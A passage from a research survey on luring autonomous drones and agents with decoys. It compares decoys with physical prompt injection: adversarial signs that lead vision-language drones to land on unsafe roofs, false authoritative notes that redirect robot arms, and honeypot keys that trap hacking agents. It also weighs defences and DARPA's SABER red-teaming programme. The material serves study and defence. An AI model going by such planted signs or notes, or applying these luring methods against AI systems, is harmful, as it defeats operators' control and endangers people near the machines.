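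| Condition | Records exported | Agent caught using the fake key |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | Not applicable |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | Not applicable |
| Leak replaced by the fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that traps must lie on the attacker's path, not beside it. This is plausible, but the redesign moved the bait onto the path and removed the real key at the same time, so the agent could no longer take the real key instead. The agent's instructions also named the place where the bait lay, so the 19 successes show that the agent used what it found there, but can't show that the bait drew it from elsewhere. Closing the leak had already reduced exports to zero, so the bait could not reduce them further.

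In another test, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. A dummy launcher can have the same drawback if it attracts the defender's own drones.

Hacking agents can learn to suspect bait. *Say Shibboleth* reports that one agent correctly identified freely available honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, and 19% of the time without them. Agents may do worse against convincing fakes. In *Honeyval* (2026), honeypots that used language models to write their replies mostly fooled the hacking agents and held most of them for longer than a rule-based honeypot did. In most pairings of honeypot and agent, the honeypot also cost less to run than the attack.

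*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) treats suspicion as part of choosing a target. Its agent, which has a limited budget, screens machines before connecting, ranks those that pass, and can stop after connecting if a machine looks fake. The ranking is similar to a drone policy multiplying a launcher's value by the probability that it is real. But a hacking agent can leave a suspicious machine and try another, while a drone that flies close enough to recognise a dummy may already be within the crew's range.

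### Written signs and robots

Some experimental robots and drones use a vision-language model to decide what to do, and such a model may act on text it sees in the world. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied signs that an attacker places in a machine's view. The attacker can query the model and knows its task and standing instructions, but can't see its internals or alter the camera image. A program searches for wording and colours that work across many views of a scene.

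In one task, the model must choose which of two roofs is safe for a drone's emergency landing. In tests on still images, GPT-4o chose the dangerous roof 72.8% of the time when it had a sign on it and never when it didn't. For InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, the rates were 66.4% with a sign and 15.5% without one. The chosen words in plain colours succeeded against GPT-4o in only 25.5% of cases, so the sign's appearance mattered as well as its meaning.

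The team also ran the landing in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but when the other roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", it landed there in 92% of runs.

The drone's task is still to find a safe roof, and this sign gives it a false belief about which roof is safe. Despite the attack's name, the sign gives no command, so by the definition used here, the drone was lured. A test with CloudTrack, a system that searches drone video for an object described in words, also counts as luring. The researchers labelled a civilian car with the name of the police force whose patrol car the system was looking for, and it reported the civilian car as the match. Attacks of this kind succeeded in about 92% of cases with both models.

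A sign telling a small robot car to proceed is a real command. Burbano and colleagues printed such signs and photographed them with the car's camera while another vehicle blocked the way. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it was at the side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. These figures count decisions about photographs, not collisions. In one explanation, the model wrote that the sign suggested it was "safe to move forward". If that explanation reflects how the model decided, a command can work partly by changing the model's belief about whether it is safe to proceed.

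In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) help show when a false label is enough to mislead a model. They put printed notes on a table in front of a robot arm and asked three models to plan how to place a fruit in the blue basket. They compared 20 notes and a harmless greeting in 5,670 trials. The notes had the intended effect in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the wrong action.

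Plain labels, such as one marking a basket as the default place for fruit, never worked. Notes written to sound authoritative, such as an operator's order or a safety rule, worked in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the user's command. The plain labels probably failed because the user had already named the basket or given the rule for choosing it. In the landing test, the user left the choice of roof to the model, so a label could determine it. A drone told to search an area for launchers has to make a similar choice, and a decoy can influence it without appearing authoritative.

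One of the notes that claimed authority said only that a calibration update had disabled the blue basket. The note was false and contained no instruction, but it worked 89% of the time with GPT-4o. An instruction hierarchy would protect against it only if the model classified the statement as an attempt to override the user.

A robot can't ignore all signs, because some are true and important. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with helpful and misleading text placed in images. Without a defence, GPT-4o's plans moved towards the helpful text in 65.0% of cases and towards the misleading text in 8.0%. For GPT-5 the figures were 3.7% and 0.0%, so it resisted false signs largely by disregarding all signs. The researchers then had one copy of the model report what the text said, another judge whether to follow it, and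 a third make the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97.0% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text. DeepSeek-VL-7B, a much smaller model, followed only 38.0% of the helpful text.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models by late 2026, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for current models. The evidence from misleading charts is more recent, and even the strongest of the 13 models lost about 30 percentage points on them.

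### What each field can borrow

Research on prompt attacks has better controls than most research on luring. Li and colleagues pair each misleading chart with a clear version, and Samarakoon and colleagues replace each hostile note with a harmless one. Similarly, a fair test of a dummy launcher would repeat each flight with the dummy present, with it absent, and with an ordinary object of the same size in its place.

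Samarakoon and colleagues also split success into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note).

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, for an overall compliance rate of 26.9%. Gemini mentioned it more often, in 52.1% of trials, but complied in only 56.4% of those. Qwen was low on both measures, at 24.2% and 20.7%. The equivalent measures for a drone would be how often it detects the dummy as a launcher and how often it then flies there. If the camera misses the dummy, the dummy needs a different site or size. If the drone detects the dummy but passes it by, it has chosen a better target. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) already addresses detection for signs by searching for places where a model is likely to look.

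Keeping the parts separate also helps avoid overestimates. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests injections by adding text directly to the list of things a robot has observed. Its success rates are upper limits, because a real camera would misread some of the signs. A simulation that enters a launcher directly into a drone planner's input can overestimate a decoy's success in the same way.

In return, luring research can offer a theory of how targets compete. Studies of honeypots often record whether an agent went for the decoy, but Ghifiardi's results show how much this can depend on what else was available. Researchers could vary the value and distance of the real asset to find the point at which the agent switches targets. They could also follow the agent for longer, since an agent that clicks on a false asset may soon discover it is worthless and leave.

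AI security researchers are starting to see false surroundings as a threat in themselves. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind researchers who catalogued traps for AI agents want to look beyond classic prompt injection and treat an agent's whole information environment as a potential threat.

### A policy that cannot read

The analogy with prompt attacks fails for the small control policies that steer most agents in luring research. These policies have no input through which anyone, including their owners, could give them a new goal in words, so they would process a sign with a written order to land only as a pattern of light and dark.

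This protects the drone from injection and limits what an attacker can achieve. Someone who injects instructions into a language model can ask for anything the model can do, such as sending an email or ending a search. A crew facing a small policy can only present something the policy was trained to pursue, or search for an input or an adversarial policy that makes it fail. If the crew's decoy is unconvincing, adding a note that claims authority won't help.

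Because the policy doesn't use language, its owner can't warn it about dummies in a prompt, rank its sources of instructions, or read its reasons afterwards. In Samarakoon and colleagues' trials, the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, which gives an investigator something to look for. With a small policy, an investigator has only its observations and movements to examine. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack in those trials, but it would leave a dummy launcher visible.

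Some systems fall between these extremes. CloudTrack uses one network to find objects of a requested kind and a vision-language model to check them, so an attacker can present a false object, a false label or both. The vision-language-action models that drive robot arms accept written instructions but, as the experiments with moved objects showed, may act on remembered locations instead. If designers put a language model in charge of a drone that still relies on a trained recogniser, attackers will be able to give it false orders as well as show it false targets.

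## How a policy can be made harder to lure, and at what cost

A lure works only if the drone detects the dummy, classifies it as a launcher, rates it above the alternatives and flies within the crew's reach, so a defence can interrupt any of these steps. Ranking instructions by their source, as developers of language models do, doesn't interrupt any of them. Several of the defences below work by lowering the drone's confidence in what it detects, which an opponent can also exploit.

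### How much doubt should stop the drone

Suppose an object 5 steps away appears to be worth 12 points. If it is a trap, going there costs the drone's owner 20 points. A one-way drone would have been lost in any case, so the 20 points stand for what an opponent could learn from a drone caught intact. The alternative is the launcher from the earlier example, 8 steps away and worth 6.63 now. Each step multiplies value by 0.95. If p is the probability that the nearer object is a trap, the drone should pursue it only if

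0.95⁵ × [12(1 − p) − 20p] > 6.63.

Dividing both sides by 0.95⁵ gives 12 − 32p > 8.57, so p must be below about 10.7%.

The highest chance of a decoy that the drone could accept depends heavily on the penalty for being trapped. If a decoy were worthless but carried no penalty, the limit would be 28.6%. If capture lost the drone 100 points, the limit would be 3.1%. A trained policy doesn't calculate this limit in flight, so its owner would have to include traps and their penalty in the simulator.

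Whether the drone can get its doubt below 10.7% depends on both the number of dummies and how well it can recognise them. Suppose a check rejects 90% of dummies but also 10% of real launchers. With 100 of each, 10 dummies and 90 launchers pass, so 10% of the objects that pass are dummies. That is just low enough if every dummy is a trap. With 200 dummies, 20 pass and the share rises to 18%, so the drone should avoid even objects that have passed. The opponent can therefore defeat a fairly good check by adding more dummies, without making them more convincing.

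The opponent can also protect real equipment by making it look like a decoy. If the drone has learned that dummies tend to stand under an unusual net, the crew can hang the same net over its real launcher. The disguise doesn't have to be convincing, because a drone that is 85% sure the launcher is real will still leave it alone. Behaviour can have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues made their simulated agents deceptive enough, an observer judged a chosen decoy more likely to be the real agent than the real agent itself, with all three inference methods they tried.

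### Training against attackers

Owners can include attacks in training to teach the policy to respond correctly to misleading observations, so that the drone doesn't accept the dummy or rate it too highly. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated robot arm whose attention an attacker tries to capture with a physical pattern. After training, the robot failed 17.0% of its tasks under attack and 14.4% without one. Leaving out one part of the training raised failures under attack to 87.5%, while failures without an attack were almost unchanged at 14.2%. Tests without attacks would therefore not have revealed the difference.

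Four studies have tested related defences on drones, all in simulation and none with decoys. In *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the attack falsified readings from the drone's sensors, such as its satellite position or measured tilt. The defence trains a "teacher" network to summarise the drone's condition using information that would be unavailable in flight, including which sensor is being falsified and by how much. It then trains a "student" network to produce the same summary from the drone's last 200 sets of readings, and the flight policy acts on the student's summary.

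In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained several policies to fly a drone past moving obstacles to a destination. Each policy trained against an adversary with a different share of control over the drone's actions. They then altered what the drone observed and, in a separate test, falsified its position. No single policy performed best at every attack strength. Their method switches between the policies, favouring the one whose value estimates change least under attack. It raised the average reward by 50%, but the number of conflict-free flights rose by only about 5% compared with adversarial training, in which a policy practises against an attacker.

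In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a policy on gradually stronger alterations to its observations, then tested it with false satellite-navigation positions that were not part of its training.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, studied an attacker who overwrites the drone's commands after the policy issues them. Their defence adds a small network, called a monitor, that corrects the commands before they reach the motors.

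| What the attack altered | Study | Missions completed with the defence | Missions completed with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from one sensor | Dash and colleagues | 88% | 83% (adversarial training) |
| Readings from one or two sensors, in ways not met in training | Dash and colleagues | 50–70% | 0–5% (adversarial training) |
| Satellite position, by fixed spoofing | Panda and colleagues | 99–100% | 20–24% (best robust alternative) |
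| One kind of command | Salehi and Pattabiraman | 95% | 50% (ARMOR) |
| All four kinds of command | Salehi and Pattabiraman | 67% | 0% (ARMOR) |

Protection against one attack often did not carry over to another. ARMOR did well against false readings, but against a single overwritten command its mission completion rate was only about 10 percentage points higher than an unprotected policy's. In Panda and colleagues' test with fixed false positions, an ordinary policy did better than the best older robust policy, so hardening a policy against the wrong attack may be worse than not hardening it.

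The same study includes the test closest to luring, an "obstacle-luring" attack in which the false positions change during the flight. The new policy earned the highest reward and typically finished in up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. But the attack misled the drone about its own position rather than about what is worth pursuing, as a decoy does.

This difference limits what all four studies can show about decoys. ARMOR estimates the drone's true condition from its recent readings, but a dummy leaves the position and tilt readings correct. ASGARD's monitor restores the policy's intended command, so if the policy outputs a command to fly to the dummy, the monitor should let it through. Panda and Guo measure disturbance by comparing a policy's values for true and altered observations, but a camera picture of a dummy has no unaltered version to compare it with.

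To train a policy against decoys, its owner would need a simulator with realistic dummies and a large penalty for being trapped. The policy might then learn to reject only the dummies used in training, just as Go programs learned to resist known attacks but lost to new ones.

### Checking a target with several sensors

A second sensor can stop the drone from accepting a dummy that deceives only its camera. In the example with 200 dummies and 100 launchers, suppose a thermal camera has the same error rates as the first check but makes its errors independently. Only 2 dummies and 81 launchers would pass both checks, so the chance that an accepted object is a dummy would fall from 18% to 2.4%. However, the drone would reject 19 real launchers instead of 10, and would have to carry heavier, more expensive sensors.

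The benefit of a thermal check depends on its errors being independent of the camera's. If every dummy that fools the camera also gives off convincing heat, the thermal check adds nothing. RAND gave combined sensors as one reason for doubting attacks on military classifiers, but other sensors have weaknesses too. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical changes to a scene that mislead a network trained to recognise targets in radar images. Its chosen changes fooled the network 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 7.4% for random ones. When the attacker had few radar images to work from, the rate was 37.0%. These figures count wrong labels of any kind, so they don't show how often radar would mistake a dummy for a launcher.

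Several drones can also compare what they see. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a method for detecting false information when machines share their observations. The method separated attacks from normal operation better than an earlier one in every case tested, and its performance improved as the attacker falsified more objects. This helps when one drone sends a false report. If every drone mistakes the same dummy for a real target, however, their agreement could increase the group's confidence that it is real.

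### Taking another look before committing

A drone can also delay its decision and look at the object from another side. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose its own viewpoints. One network combines each new picture with what the agent has already seen and estimates what the object is. A policy then moves the camera and is rewarded for reducing both mistakes and uncertainty over several steps. An earlier version looked only one step ahead and often returned to views it had already seen.

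Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success across tasks including object classification, face recognition and object detection for self-driving cars. The attacks used printed patches and specially shaped objects, which may fail from some angles. The 95% figure can't be applied to decoys, because a full-size dummy launcher can look like a launcher from every angle.

The earlier example shows when another look is worthwhile. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 20% chance that the nearer object is a trap. It should normally choose the other launcher, worth 6.63. But if one extra step would tell it for certain whether the object is a trap, its expected value rises to

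0.95 × (0.8 × 9.29 + 0.2 × 6.63), or about 8.32.

Here 9.29 is the present value of 12 points at 5 steps. The drone could spend up to five steps looking and still gain.

This assumes that looking is safe. If the object is a trap and the crew catches the drone during the look, the owner loses 20 points. A one-step look has no benefit if a crew at a trap would catch the drone more than about a third of the time. The extra look therefore helps only if the drone can distinguish a dummy from a launcher while still outside the crew's range.

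### Limiting where the drone may go

An owner can confine the drone to a fixed area or limit how far it may turn off its route. The drone may still mistake a dummy for a launcher, but it can't fly to one outside the limit. If the limit is two kilometres on either side of the route, the crew has to know roughly where the drone will fly and place its dummy within that distance.

The limit also excludes real targets. If launchers are spread evenly, halving the width of the permitted corridor halves the number the drone can reach. The drone must also be allowed to go where its owner expects launchers, so a crew can put its dummies in the same places.

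Dash and colleagues explain why such limits fail when the drone's sensors are wrong. Shielding, for example, blocks actions that designers have defined as unsafe. If false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position a little at a time, each action can seem safe while the drone drifts out of its permitted area. A dummy alone doesn't cause this problem, but an opponent could use both false signals to move the drone and a dummy to attract it.

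### Retraining on identified decoys

Retraining the recogniser on pictures of identified dummies may stop the drone from accepting similar ones next time. A crew that covers its dummies with an unusual net could exploit this, because the recogniser may learn to reject anything under such a net, including a real launcher. Adding pictures of real launchers under such nets would help prevent this, if the drone's owner can get them.

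Retraining can also damage what the network already knows, and a severe loss of earlier learning is called "catastrophic forgetting". Panda and colleagues try to prevent it by using value estimates from the previous stage of training as a reference. They train the policy to keep the pattern of errors in predicting future reward similar from one stage to the next. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* gives a rough idea of the possible damage. It tested a robot without one part of its own training method, which differs from Panda's, and the failure rate on undisturbed tasks rose from 14.4% to 31.6%.

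### Asking a person

Requiring human approval lets a person stop the drone after it chooses a target and before it attacks. The person may know that a real launcher is unlikely to be in a particular clearing, or that other drones have disappeared there. But people fall for dummies too, and a crew that wants to catch the drone only needs to bring it within range. If the drone flies up to the object before asking permission to strike, approval comes too late, so the person has to decide before the approach, from a more distant and less detailed picture.

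Approval also requires a radio link, which an opponent can jam. In the example, waiting two steps reduces a target's value by nearly 10%, and a real launcher may drive away in the meantime. To reduce the operator's workload, an owner might require approval only when the drone's confidence is low, but then the operator would not review dummies that the drone accepts with high confidence.

### DARPA's SABER programme

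Nearly all of the evidence for these defences comes from simulation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sees a similar gap in the evidence about attacks. According to *SABER*, its page on a programme for testing military AI, such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to build a red team, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, and to test autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

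DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers have also concentrated too much on the model. An attacker can instead manipulate the sensors, the flow of data or the surroundings, for example by placing a dummy launcher.

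The programme has one exercise for ground vehicles and a later one for drones with rotors. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). One slide labels a decoy, a camouflaged object and a target, so the exercises may include decoys.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to very little. The team will have to deal with more than one sensor and try to degrade the decisions of a person supervising the system. The experiments will also include poisoned training data.

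Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C), with P = N/B.

B is the system's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights θ add up to 1. For ground vehicles, performance means average speed, so a better attack lowers P and raises R. For drones, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as N and the success rate as B. If these definitions are taken literally, a better attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. Using the success rate under attack as N would correct this.

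DARPA appears to have published no test results by early December 2026. The public news has been about contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and in May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. According to SIGNAL Media, the programme begins with four months of planning, then nine months on ground vehicles, then the drone exercise. If the programme started between the two announcements, the drone tests would begin between about March and June 2027.

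Their results may never become public, because participants need security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The agency also says that SABER "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share feedback with the teams whose systems it attacks. The programme could therefore show how well decoys work against drones without testing any of the remedies above.

### What a fair luring test would measure

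A fair test has to include an opponent. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, points out that testing a model only under normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves with an adversary present. For luring, the basic measure is how often the drone reaches the place the opponent chose in advance, minus how often it reaches that place on matching flights without the dummy. SABER's mission failure rate can't measure this because it doesn't distinguish a drone that flew to a dummy from one that crashed or found nothing.

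The number of flights needed depends on the size of the effect. If 60% of drones arrive with the dummy present and 10% without it, about 15 flights of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the testers would need about 300 of each. They could run most of these in simulation and use a smaller number of real flights to check whether the simulator predicts arrivals correctly.

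If the test measured only how often a drone flew to a dummy, a drone that never approached anything would get the best score. The test therefore also has to count losses and missed targets, including on flights with no dummy. The table compares two hypothetical policies, each of which gains 10 points for hitting a launcher and loses 20 for flying to a dummy.

| Result per 100 flights | Trusting policy | Cautious policy |
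|---|---|---|
| Dummy present: drone flies to it | 40 | 10 |
| Dummy present: drone hits the launcher | 50 | 40 |
| Dummy present: total score | −300 | 200 |
| No dummy: drone hits the launcher | 90 | 60 |
| No dummy: total score | 900 | 600 |

The cautious policy is better only if dummies appear on more than 37.5% of flights. An owner who tested both policies only against dummies would choose the cautious one even if dummies were rare in practice. The test should also include real launchers that look like dummies, to show how easily an opponent could exploit the policy's caution.

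Finally, a test should give the opponent a chance to adapt. In the FlyTrap tests, two of the three checks caught fewer attacks once the researchers adapted the patterns to evade them. A luring test could run in rounds, with the crew changing the dummy's appearance or position after seeing where the drones went. In SABER, the red team will also learn from each assessment, but without any back-and-forth with the system's owners. The testers should report the arrival rate, losses and missed targets for every round, along with what the crew knew and how much time and money it spent. After the owner retrains the policy, they should repeat the rounds with dummies that were not in the new training data.
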